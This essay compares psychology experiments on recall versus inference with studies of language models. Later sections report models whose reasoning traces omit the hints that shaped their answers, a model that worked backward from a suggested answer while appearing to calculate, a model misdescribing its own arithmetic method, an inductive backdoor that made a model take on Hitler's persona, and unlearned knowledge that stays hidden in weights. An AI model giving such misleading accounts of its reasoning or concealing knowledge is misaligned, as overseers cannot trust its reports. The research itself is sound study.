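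*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) raises the possibility of another nutrient story, this time about revision, in which some mechanism copies each correction along the row. The mechanism would have to change "John is bald" to "Harry is bald" and "John is happy" to "Harry is happy", so it would be treating the name as a unit. But the speaker would still recall every answer, because the mechanism would have made the changes when the correction arrived, not when somebody asked the question. Learning, loss and revision show how someone's knowledge is organized, but they can't always show when the reasoning took place.

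Wright instead questions why this evidence should favour a theory about the meanings of words, when one could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add that a single brain state contributes to all ten sentences about John. This objection matters a great deal to a philosopher of language but less here, because on either description, one state contributes to ten answers.

Philosophers also disagree about whether any of this counts as knowledge. Evans himself held that tacit knowledge of this kind serves only for speaking and understanding a language, and that a speaker cannot combine it with her other beliefs to reach new conclusions. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and argues that it is not knowledge, because it has no connection with reasons or justification. The tests can show how someone arrives at an answer without settling that dispute.

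### Timing the answer

If working out an answer when asked takes more steps than recalling it, it should also take more time. Allan Collins and Ross Quillian used this idea in an experiment published in 1969 to test whether people store a fact such as "a canary has skin" or infer it from more general facts. People read short sentences and pressed one button if a sentence was true and another if it was false.

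Their theory came from a computer model of memory that Quillian had built. The model stores each fact at the most general level where it holds, so "can sing" is stored with canaries, "can fly" with birds and "has skin" with animals. This saves a lot of storage, since a person who learns that animals have skin does not have to learn it again for every species. But to confirm that a canary has skin, she has to go from canary to bird and then to animal.

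The times followed that order. People took about 1.31 seconds to confirm sentences like "a canary can sing", 1.38 seconds for those like "a canary can fly" and 1.47 seconds for those like "a canary has skin". Each extra level added a little under a tenth of a second.

But people have also heard far more about canaries singing than about canaries having skin. They might have stored both facts directly and be slower to retrieve the less familiar one. Carol Conrad tested this in 1972 by accounting for how readily people associate each property with each animal. She found that the strength of this association explained response times better than the number of levels did.

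Other results were hard to reconcile with the hierarchy. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although both are one step from "bird". They are also quicker to agree that a dog is an animal than that it is a mammal, even though the hierarchy puts "mammal" in between. Okabayashi and Amemiya measured retrieval times again in Japan (*Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory*, 1993), and most of their results supported Collins and Quillian's network, but some did not.

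A person who answers slowly may be working the answer out or recalling something unfamiliar. A fair comparison needs questions that are equally familiar but differ in how much reasoning they require. These are hard to find because people usually have to reason about the things they seldom hear.

Some questions avoid the problem because hardly anyone has memorized the answer. For example, most people can work out that September is the last month in alphabetical order by running through the twelve names, but few have ever learned it. Cameron Camp, Janet Lachman and Roy Lachman argued in 1980 that people answer some general-knowledge questions by retrieving the answer directly from memory and others by inference. Which method someone uses also depends on the person, since someone who heard the question about the months last week may just remember the answer.

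### When reasoning is faster than remembering

Lynne Reder's experiments, published in 1982, show that a quick answer does not necessarily come from memory.

Reder had people read short stories and then judge sentences about them. Some people had to say whether they had read that exact sentence, and others whether it was plausible given the story. If a story described a house with a leaking roof and cracked walls, "the house needed repairs" would be plausible whether or not that sentence had appeared in the story. Reder tested people immediately, after 20 minutes or after two days.

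As the delay grew, people who had to recognise exact sentences became slower, as one would expect if their memories were fading, but people judging plausibility became faster. Reder proposed that soon after reading, the people judging plausibility tended to search their memory for the sentence itself, even though the task didn't require it. Two days later that search was no longer very useful, so they went straight to judging whether the sentence made sense.

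A second piece of evidence comes from the plausible sentences that had appeared in the stories. If people were retrieving these sentences, having read them should have helped. It did at first, but the advantage shrank as the delay grew. This is better evidence than speed alone because the sentences being compared are about equally plausible and differ mainly in whether the person could have stored them.

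Reder's results also mean that a person may work out an answer even when she has it stored in memory. A witness who says that the shop door was locked may remember trying the handle, or she may be inferring it because it was past midnight and shops lock their doors. She may even have the memory but use the inference because it is quicker. Finding that someone had encountered a fact therefore does not prove that she recalled it when she answered.

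### Asking people how they did it

An experimenter can also ask adults and older children whether they recalled the answer or worked it out. Psychologists have done this most thoroughly for simple arithmetic, where the steps in each method are easy to count.

To add 6 and 3, a child can start at 6 and count up three more. Guy Groen and John Parkman reported in 1972 that young schoolchildren's answer times rose by about 0.4 seconds for each unit of the smaller number, which is a reasonable speed for silent counting. Adults' times rose by only about 0.02 seconds per unit, or fifty numbers a second, which is too fast for conscious counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the sum and count in only about one trial in twenty. Their average time would then rise by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 seconds per unit, which matches the adult result even though neither remembering nor counting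 happens at that rate.

Robert Siegler found in 1987 that average solution times had hidden the variety of methods children use to add. He gave 68 children in kindergarten and the first two years of school a set of additions and asked after each one how they had solved it. Their average times suggested that they all counted on from the larger number, but the children reported using that method on only 36% of trials. On the rest, they said they had remembered the answer, counted both numbers from one, broken the sum into easier ones or guessed.

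The children's reports of how they got their answers fit their answering times. When a child said he had counted on from the larger number, the size of the smaller number predicted his time well, much better than it did on the other trials. This is a good reason to believe the reports, since a six-year-old is unlikely to adjust his answering times to fit the explanation he is about to give.

Reports can still be wrong. In a 1998 study by Siegler and Elsbeth Stern, children solved problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, which have an obvious shortcut because the last two numbers cancel. Most of the children began using the shortcut before they could report it. They answered too quickly to have done the addition and subtraction, but still said they had done both.

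Adults are also open to suggestion. Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft showed in 2001 that the methods adults report using for simple arithmetic depend on the instructions. More people report remembering the answers when the instructions hint that this is usual, and more report other methods when the instructions emphasise those. An experimenter who asks how someone reached an answer can therefore suggest the reply, just as Socrates could.

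Practice makes it even harder to tell recall from working out. In "alphabet arithmetic", people check statements such as "A + 2 = C" by counting through the letters. Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp reported in 1991 that each extra letter at first added about half a second to the response time. After many sessions, the number of letters made almost no difference, which suggests that people had begun to remember the answers. When Logan and Klapp then gave them letters they had not practised, the extra time for counting returned. This is Evans's test with new combinations, except that the familiar items come from a list and the new ones need the rule.

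But practised reasoning may also become fast without turning into memory. Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot argued in 2013 that adults might still solve very small additions by a counting-like procedure, so quick and automatic that it feels like remembering. If they are right, someone who answers quickly and honestly reports "I just knew it" may still have worked the answer out. Researchers have disagreed about the adults' 0.02 seconds per unit for more than fifty years.

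### Answers from a missing memory

People can also work out an answer from having no memory of an event. A man asked whether an elephant walked past his house last week says "no" immediately. He almost certainly never stored the fact that no elephant went by. He reasons, perhaps without noticing, that he would know if one had.

Collins and his colleagues called this a lack-of-knowledge inference. In 1981, Collins and Dedre Gentner reported experiments showing that people are more willing to make it when the event would have been important and when they know a lot about the subject. That is sensible, because in both cases they would probably remember the event if it had happened.

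Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. Suppose that an event was as likely as not to have happened, that a person would remember it with probability *r* if it had, and that she never remembers things that did not happen. If she has no memory of it, the probability that it happened is

(1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)

For a fire in her own street, with *r* = 0.95, this is about 5%. For a van parked across the road, with *r* = 0.3, it is about 41%, so a confident "no" would be a mistake. People go wrong when they overestimate *r*, for example because they have forgotten that they were out of the country that week.

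A quick "I don't know" can have a similar source. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey reported in 1981 that people very quickly say they don't know when they have nothing relevant in memory. In one experiment, people memorised some facts about imaginary characters and explicit statements that certain other things were unknown. They were slower to say "don't know" about the things they had learned were unknown than about things nobody had mentioned, probably because they found something in memory and had to examine it.

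An experimenter can test whether a "no" came from a missing memory by varying how memorable the event would have been. If it did, the man's confidence should fall when she asks about a cat instead of an elephant. If he instead remembers sitting at the window all week and seeing only rain, the change should matter less.

### Why one answer is not enough

All these methods rely on patterns across many answers. They compare new combinations with familiar ones, sentences about John with sentences about Harry, or problems that need three steps with problems that need one. A single answer can't show such a pattern, and even knowing exactly how long it took adds little.

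Suppose a person takes 1.2 seconds on average to recall an answer and 1.6 seconds to work one out, and her times in both cases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. One answer that takes 1.6 seconds favours working out by only about 1.6 to 1. If 25 independent answers average 1.6 seconds, and she produced them all in the same way, they favour working out by about 270,000 to 1.

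If she recalled half of the answers and worked out the rest, her average time would be about 1.4 seconds, which wouldn't favour either explanation no matter how many answers she gave. The experimenter would then have to check whether the questions that took longer were the ones that needed more steps.

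## Telling recall from working out in language models

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every word it writes, so timing a word reveals little about whether the model recalled it or worked it out. But unlike psychologists, testers can ask the same model thousands of questions, stop it from writing out its reasoning, sometimes search its training data, and change its internal states while it answers.

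### Facts that nobody can work out

The simplest approach is to ask questions that a model can answer only from recall. Li looks for facts that nobody could work out from other known facts or from regularities in language. One example is Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at Li's university whose challenges have idiosyncratic Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up challenge titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest, which it could not have worked out by reasoning.

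Li removed questions that a rule can answer, such as those about arithmetic on years, alphabetical order or the systematic names of chemical elements. This would have excluded the question about which month comes last alphabetically. Li also removed questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, since these are often ambiguous. When a question asks for a computer scientist's research field, the model must also name a paper, system, institution or co-author, because the field alone would be too easy to guess.

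The best models answer 22–28% of the most obscure questions correctly, and Li attributes part of that to luck or partial information. The preprint, from the company Pine AI, also has a single author, so many of these choices depend on one person's judgement. Still, a correct answer about an obscure founding year is much better evidence of recall than a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it.

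### Stored facts that a model fails to produce

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these two kinds of failure. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. They tested 13 models with and without reasoning traces and collected eight answers to each question, over four million in all.

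One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions recreate the setting in which a model probably encountered this fact. They give the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name, and the model has to continue the text or answer a question about it. Four more questions leave out the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, with one formal and one casual wording in each pair. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these four.

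A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage, without writing a reasoning trace. They count it as *known* only if the model passes all four questions without the passage. Combining the two gives five profiles, in which "thinking" means writing a reasoning trace before the answer:

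| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

A model could also know a fact without thinking yet fail both questions with the passage. This happened in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which the researchers attributed to noise.

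The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results. With thinking, they failed on 11–12%. In Gemma 3, a family of smaller Google models, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, but recall failures became more common.

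Rare facts are particularly hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly all the models, except when they were multiple choice. A model that cannot name the band when given the bassist can often pick it from a list, so it must have stored something about the connection.

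Given these results, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. But the size of the gap between encoding and knowing depends partly on the definitions, because a model needs only one success out of two to count as encoding a fact and four out of four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, and the passage gave no help. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this overstates the effect, but a gap would appear even if every question were equally hard.

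The passage, which averages 116 words, may also contain clues that help a model infer the answer rather than recall it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma model's 85% failure rate shows that the passages don't make the answers obvious to every model. A stronger model might still infer more from the same clues.

The "95–98% encoded" figure does not apply to facts in general. These facts come from the most prominent part of each Wikipedia page, and developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training. On Li's most obscure questions, the best models failed about three times in four.

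Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and casual wordings, but wording matters a great deal when the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. A model that still answers Warsaw must be relying on its memory, since nothing in the prompt supports that answer. A model that answers London may also have the right answer stored but follow the prompt. Changing only the wording of the question altered how often one model gave the stored answer by 95 percentage points, although the abstract puts the maximum at 80. For Pythia-2.8B, inserting a short passage about plant cells before the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%.

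### How a reasoning trace can help recall

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to write reasoning traces, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not know directly. It recovered 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded, or 5–15% according to a figure caption. The researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. If models were instead working the facts out, whether they had stored them should matter less.

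The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because facts that a model has not stored may also be harder to infer. A model that has stored the founding year of a famous football club has probably also stored the club's first ground, its early players and the date of its first match, and could use these to work out the year. If a model never stored the founding year of an obscure club, it probably has little other information from which to infer it.

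Suppose that thinking never helped a model recall facts and only let it infer them from related ones. If the model had enough related facts to infer 50% of the encoded facts and 10% of the others, both recovery rates would be well within the reported ranges. Although Calderon and colleagues concede that the contrast does not by itself rule out inference, they consider recall the simpler explanation because the questions need only one fact. That is reasonable, but a model may infer an answer even when it has that answer stored, as Reder found that people do.

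They have better evidence against another explanation, that thinking just makes answers more varied and so gives the model more chances to be right. In the models trained to write traces, answers became more consistently correct, which extra variety can't explain. The Gemma models had no such training and wrote traces only when prompted to. Their answers became less consistent, so extra variety may explain their results.

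One could separate recall from inference by comparing facts a model has encoded with facts it hasn't, matched for how many related facts the model knows. Another option is to ask questions whose answers nobody can infer. Li used such questions to compare 30 pairs of models with and without thinking. Thinking improved the score in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 percentage points, with results ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The benefit disappeared for the most obscure facts, which fits the idea that thinking helps to retrieve facts but cannot supply missing ones. However, the small average is hard to interpret because some models refused to answer more often when thinking.

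In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the trace contributes. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge is the same with or without it. Reasoning improved performance on two sets of mostly simple factual questions, even when the model had 100 tries at each. It did not help detectably more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, although there were fewer than a hundred multi-step questions.

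They then replaced the trace written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with this filler. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole improvement. Every extra word gives the model another round of computation before it answers, and it can apparently use those rounds even when the words mean nothing. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which performance declined.

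Real traces still worked better than filler, and related facts seem to account for much of the difference. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's traces, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as cues. The cues helped more than filler of the same length, even with reasoning switched off.

When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model got it wrong without reasoning. When it reasoned, its trace listed all ten kings. Given only the facts about the first nine, it correctly named Birendra as the tenth, but when filler of the same length replaced those facts, it named the seventh king. Even the correct answer was not pure recall, because the model retrieved the name from memory but had to keep count to know which name to give.

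The researchers removed statements that linked the answer to the question but did not delete every mention of the answer. Some lists may therefore have contained the right name in another context, which would make it easier to guess and weaken the cues as evidence.

### Why a reasoning trace does not prove working out

The filler experiment shows that some of the benefit of writing a trace comes from computation that does not appear in the words. In one case, the model needed a trace to give the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The trace only restated the question and planned a web search the model could not carry out. Meaningless filler of similar length also produced the right year.

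In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained a model to reason through trivia questions, rewarding correct answers and proper format but not the reasoning. Its score on new questions from the same collection rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The reasoning traces grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt saw no clear improvement in the reasoning. Often the trained model just stated the correct answer sooner. They suggest that the right trace for recall is whatever retrieves the memory, whether or not a person would recognise it as reasoning.

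Traces can also omit the source of an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to prompts and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The trace mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the rest, someone reading the trace would have credited the model with an answer that the questioner had supplied.

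Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by five. The model could not calculate the cosine, but the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked back from 4 to get a cosine of about 0.8, but its written steps looked as if it had calculated the cosine first.

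The best way to check a reasoning trace is to remove or change it and see whether the answer stays the same. If it does, the model did not need those steps. A different answer shows that the model needed something about the trace, but finding out what requires comparisons with filler text and altered steps.

### Combining facts learned separately

Questions whose answers nobody is likely to have written down give better evidence of working out. For example, which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died? Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts appear in many places, but the combination is probably not in a model's training data.

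In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-part questions of this kind. When a model answered both parts correctly separately, it still failed the combined question about 40% of the time, and larger models did no better on this measure. A correct answer to the combined question could also be misleading, because a model might get there without working it out. If the question asks for the capital of the country where a scientist was born, the model might guess a common capital or recall a text that mentions the scientist and the city together.

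Balesni, Korbak and Evans removed these shortcuts by inventing the facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024; revised under this title in 2025). They fine-tuned models on separate documents stating, for instance, that one made-up person was married to another and that the second was born in a certain city. They then asked where the first person's spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, but could answer when allowed to write out their reasoning. Here the trace does appear to matter, because the models had never read the combined fact and could not produce it without writing the intermediate step.

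The models did better when they had learned one of the two facts in pretraining, so their failure with invented facts does not show that models can never combine facts silently. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested newer models on questions that combine real facts, like the one about Tesla, without allowing a reasoning trace. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions correctly, compared with about 10% and 4% for the much older GPT-4. Greenblatt tried to exclude guesses and remembered combinations, but nobody can do so completely with real facts, so a correct answer without a trace may have been recalled or worked out silently.

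### Inferring a rule from scattered examples

Models can also work something out during training. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and one labelled only as City 50337. No training example identified the city. Afterwards, the models could identify it as Paris and answer questions about the country it was in. In another experiment, models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function that connected them. The results were unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated rules.

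No training document stated that City 50337 was Paris, so the models must have inferred it. But they may have done so during fine-tuning. Their weights might already have linked City 50337 with Paris by the time of the question, and the answer would then be recall of a fact that was never stated in training. As with Evans's speakers, a successful inference does not show when it took place.

Later experiments found that such inferences can go well beyond what the training examples state. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, and his name did not appear in the examples. The model began to answer as Hitler, including on subjects the details did not cover.

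### Altered, unfinished and unpublished problems

Testers can check for contamination by changing a problem and seeing whether the model still solves it. If the model memorised the answer rather than working it out, it should do worse when the numbers change. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular test. The strongest models scored about as well on the new problems as on the old ones, but some others scored several percentage points lower. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the wording of the old problems, which suggests that some of those problems were in their training data.

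Results are harder to interpret when an alteration changes the method a problem requires. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues changed difficult competition problems slightly so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on these versions. Some models kept applying the old method, which suggests that they had recalled it without checking whether it still fitted. But the new versions were also harder, so a capable student with no memory of the originals would probably have done worse on them too.

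Cutting a problem short gives a more direct test of memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a well-known mathematics test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, although for most problems the first 60% doesn't give enough information to work out the answer. On problems compiled after the model's release, it completed none and answered 2% correctly. This is very clear evidence of contamination, because neither luck nor good reasoning plausibly explains the results.

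Given this evidence, a high score on MATH-500 cannot establish that the model can solve new problems. The evidence still doesn't prove that the model recalls the answer when it sees a full problem from the test, because the model might work out an easy answer that it also has in memory.

Unpublished problems avoid this difficulty. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, sets six new problems each year. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six, as confirmed by official grading. Because the problems were new, it could not have stored their solutions unless close equivalents were already in circulation. It could still have recalled theorems and standard techniques, so it probably worked out the solutions using methods it had learned.

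### Tracing an answer to its source

Researchers who can search a model's training data can look for where an answer came from. Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from the company Cohere. They estimated how much each of five million sampled pretraining documents had influenced the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems.

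The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions. For the smaller model, they contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only about 7% of the mathematics problems. Different factual questions also depended on different documents. For mathematics, documents that influenced one answer tended to influence others of the same type, and many of them showed how to carry out a procedure. These results are consistent with the models recalling the facts but working out the mathematical answers with a learned method. The evidence is indirect because the influence scores are approximations and the sample contained only a small part of the training data.

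OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the full training data of the institute's own models, trillions of tokens, for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. This is the closest equivalent for a language model to Meno's assurance that nobody taught the boy geometry, and it is better in one respect because anyone can repeat the search. But the search misses paraphrases, and a matching passage does not show that the model used it.

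Other researchers trace the intermediate steps inside the model. In its 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin without writing any steps. The researchers found internal activity corresponding to Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

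Replacing the model's representation of Texas is more informative than finding it, because a model might represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas" without using it to answer. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer to California's capital, so the intermediate step must have contributed. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined working out the answer with recalling a stored association.

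The same study shows that a model's account of how it reached an answer may reveal little about what it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of its computation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, it described the school method of carrying the one. The children in Siegler and Stern's study similarly reported doing the full sum when they had used a shortcut.

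Such tracing is slow and often fails. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. Anthropic later released tools for tracing smaller open models, which let outsiders test the method. For most commercial models, outsiders still have to judge from the answers alone.

### Plato's problem put to ChatGPT

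*An exploration into the nature of ChatGPT's mathematical knowledge* (2025) describes a conversation in which Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave ChatGPT the problem from the *Meno*. They had only its answers as evidence. The version they used was based on GPT-4, which was already old when the paper came out. According to the University of Cambridge, where Stylianides is a professor of mathematics education, they expected ChatGPT to reproduce Socrates' famous solution.

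When researchers asked a language model to double the area of a square, it used algebra and multiplied the side by √2. They tried to lead it into doubling the side, the mistake the boy makes in Plato's *Meno*, but it didn't. When they objected that its answer was only an approximation, it kept to algebra. It gave the construction on the diagonal only after they said they were disappointed that it could not provide an "elegant and exact" answer. Yet when they asked about Plato's dialogue, it described the solution well.

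Stylianides argues that a model relying only on memory would almost certainly have gone straight to the diagonal. This does not follow, because the model could have stored both solutions. Multiplying the side by √2 is standard school algebra and probably appears in far more texts than Socrates' lesson. In the American Mathematical Society's *Tony's Take October 2025* (2025), the mathematician Tony Phillips treats both answers as recalled, the second with some prompting. WikiProfile makes his reading more plausible, since models often store facts that they produce only with the right prompt.

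In complaining, the researchers also told the model that there was a better answer than the one with √2, and that this answer was exact and elegant. For this problem, that nearly describes the construction on the diagonal.

Marco and Stylianides then asked ChatGPT to double the area of a rectangle while keeping its proportions. It again used algebra. When they asked whether the solution with the diagonal could be adapted, it correctly replied that a rectangle's own diagonal does not work, but wrongly concluded that there was no geometrical solution.

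One solution is to draw a square on each of two adjacent sides of the rectangle and use their diagonals as the sides of the new rectangle. For a rectangle of 2 by 3, the diagonals are √8 and √18. The new area is √8 × √18 = √144 = 12, twice the original 6, and the proportions are the same because both sides have grown by a factor of √2.

Marco considers it extremely unlikely that the false claim came from the model's stored knowledge. He is probably right that the training data didn't contain this exact claim. But that is weak evidence of reasoning, since a model can produce a false sentence by following familiar patterns of wording. Phillips suggests that the model failed to find a geometrical solution in what it had learned. If so, its claim is like that of a man who says no elephant passed his house because he remembers none. That would be a kind of inference, but not the geometrical reasoning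 the experiment was meant to detect.

ChatGPT also doubled an equilateral triangle correctly after some prompting for a geometrical method. Phillips counts this as knowledge generated from experience, and points out that Marco and Stylianides had first taught ChatGPT the method for the rectangle, which it then applied to the triangle. This resembles the transfer tests that followed the geometry lectures in Patagonia. It is reasonable evidence that the model could apply something from the conversation to a different figure, though doubling a triangle is also a textbook exercise whose solution it might have stored.

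Marco and Stylianides warn against reading too much into the results, because they could not see inside the model. They say the answers would look to a user like a mixture of retrieval and reasoning on the spot, but they do not claim that the model thinks like a person. A single conversation cannot support a much stronger claim, because ChatGPT might have started with the diagonal on another run, and earlier questions could have influenced later answers.

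In a stronger version, the researchers would ask the model the first question in a hundred fresh conversations and vary the later requests separately. They would ask for an exact answer in some conversations, ask for a geometrical one in others, and in others mention disappointment without saying what was missing. They could also use an open model with searchable training data and include figures with no published solution.

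Repeating the original conversation with a newer model would be less informative because the rectangle construction and the full text of the exchange are now public. A newer model that gives the right answer may be recalling it from its training data.

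## When the answer comes only after training or from a probe

Sometimes a model consistently fails a kind of question and then gets it right after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may have drawn out knowledge the model already had, or it may have taught the model that knowledge, and test scores alone are not enough to tell which. Suppose two models each get 25% on four-option chemistry questions, no better than guessing, and both get 90% on new questions after training on the same examples. The first had learned the chemistry in pretraining but always picked option A before the fine-tuning, while the second knew no chemistry and learned it from the examples.

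Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the difference has practical consequences. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a capability a model already has, but teaching it a missing one takes more of both. A developer who tests a model for dangerous knowledge and finds none will want to know whether an afternoon of training would change the result.

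### Training on some facts and testing others

A history teacher has a pupil who gets every date wrong, apparently on purpose. If she tells him the date of a battle and he repeats it, she learns nothing about what he knew before. But suppose she goes over the dates of forty battles, and he then correctly dates ten others she never mentioned. If nobody could work out those ten from the forty, he must have known them already.

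Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this logic to unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained language model. After unlearning, the model gets questions that test this knowledge wrong, but the facts may still be in its weights.

They count a fact as removed if the weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights would have been the same had the true year been 1949. This is the same check used for leading questions, applied to weights instead of a questioner.

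Nobody can run that comparison directly, so Deeb and Roger use a test like the teacher's. They randomly divide a set of facts into five groups, train the model on four, and test it on the fifth. The training can undo a general tendency to withhold such answers, but it can't supply the answers in the fifth group. If the model gets more of those right than luck would explain, the answers must already have been in its weights.

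The test is valid only if the same training doesn't help a model that never learned the facts answer the held-out questions. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen these people and trained it on four of the five groups of questions about them. Its best score on the fifth group was 31.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Each group had only 157 questions, so luck could account for most of that difference.

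Their main collection lists major twentieth-century events and their years. They used it, along with two other collections of facts that models learn in pretraining, to test three unlearning methods, mostly on Meta's Llama 3 8B. In every case, the model's score on the held-back facts after training was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training, so most of the facts had still been in the model after unlearning.

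The 88% recovery figure includes some credit for guessing, as any multiple-choice result does. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, which would count as 31% recovery. An 88% recovery would mean a score of about 70%. Assuming blind guesses and no slips, the original model knows 73% of the answers and the retrained one 61%, so about 83% of the knowledge has come back. This slightly lower figure doesn't change the conclusion.

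A more serious worry is that the control used invented birthdays, while the main result concerns real events, whose dates are less independent of one another. After training on hundreds of real dates, a model might estimate another event's year more accurately from its general knowledge of history, without having stored that year. One could test this with events that took place after the model's pretraining ended. If training on some of them improved its answers about the others, part of the 88% would be informed guessing.

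Failure on the held-back group is much weaker evidence than success. When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes that are easy to reverse, in which case the facts may really be gone. But each fact could also be hidden separately in the model, so that training on some would not recover the rest.

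They tried to create the second situation by storing invented birthdays in one half of a model's layers, then training only the other half to withhold some of them while still giving others. The facts must still have been there, because the second round of training didn't change the half that held them. The model's accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. So the test can find facts that a model hides selectively, at least in this artificial case.

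In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues compared models that had hidden knowledge of a dangerous subject with models that had never learned it. They trained the second group from scratch on pretraining data with the subject filtered out. These models resisted later training on the subject for much longer than models that had learned it and then had safeguards added. This result is about how much training a model needs, which is a different kind of evidence from success on untaught facts.

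### Counting the bits that training supplies

Psychologists can detect a forgotten memory by how quickly someone relearns it, and researchers could time a model's relearning in the same way. Deeb and Roger object that this test has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many training steps would show that the knowledge was missing. Donoway and colleagues measure information rather than training steps.

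They start from the model's loss on an example, which measures how much the correct answer surprises it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits. Blind guessing among four options gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 93% gives about 0.1 bits. Training then goes through *n* examples in order. Before the model learns from each one, the researchers record its loss on that example, and when training is over they measure its average loss on new examples. The excess description length, or EDL, is

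EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the recorded losses and *L* is the final loss on new examples.

Here are two invented models, each trained on eight examples. Both start with a loss of 2 bits and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits on new examples.

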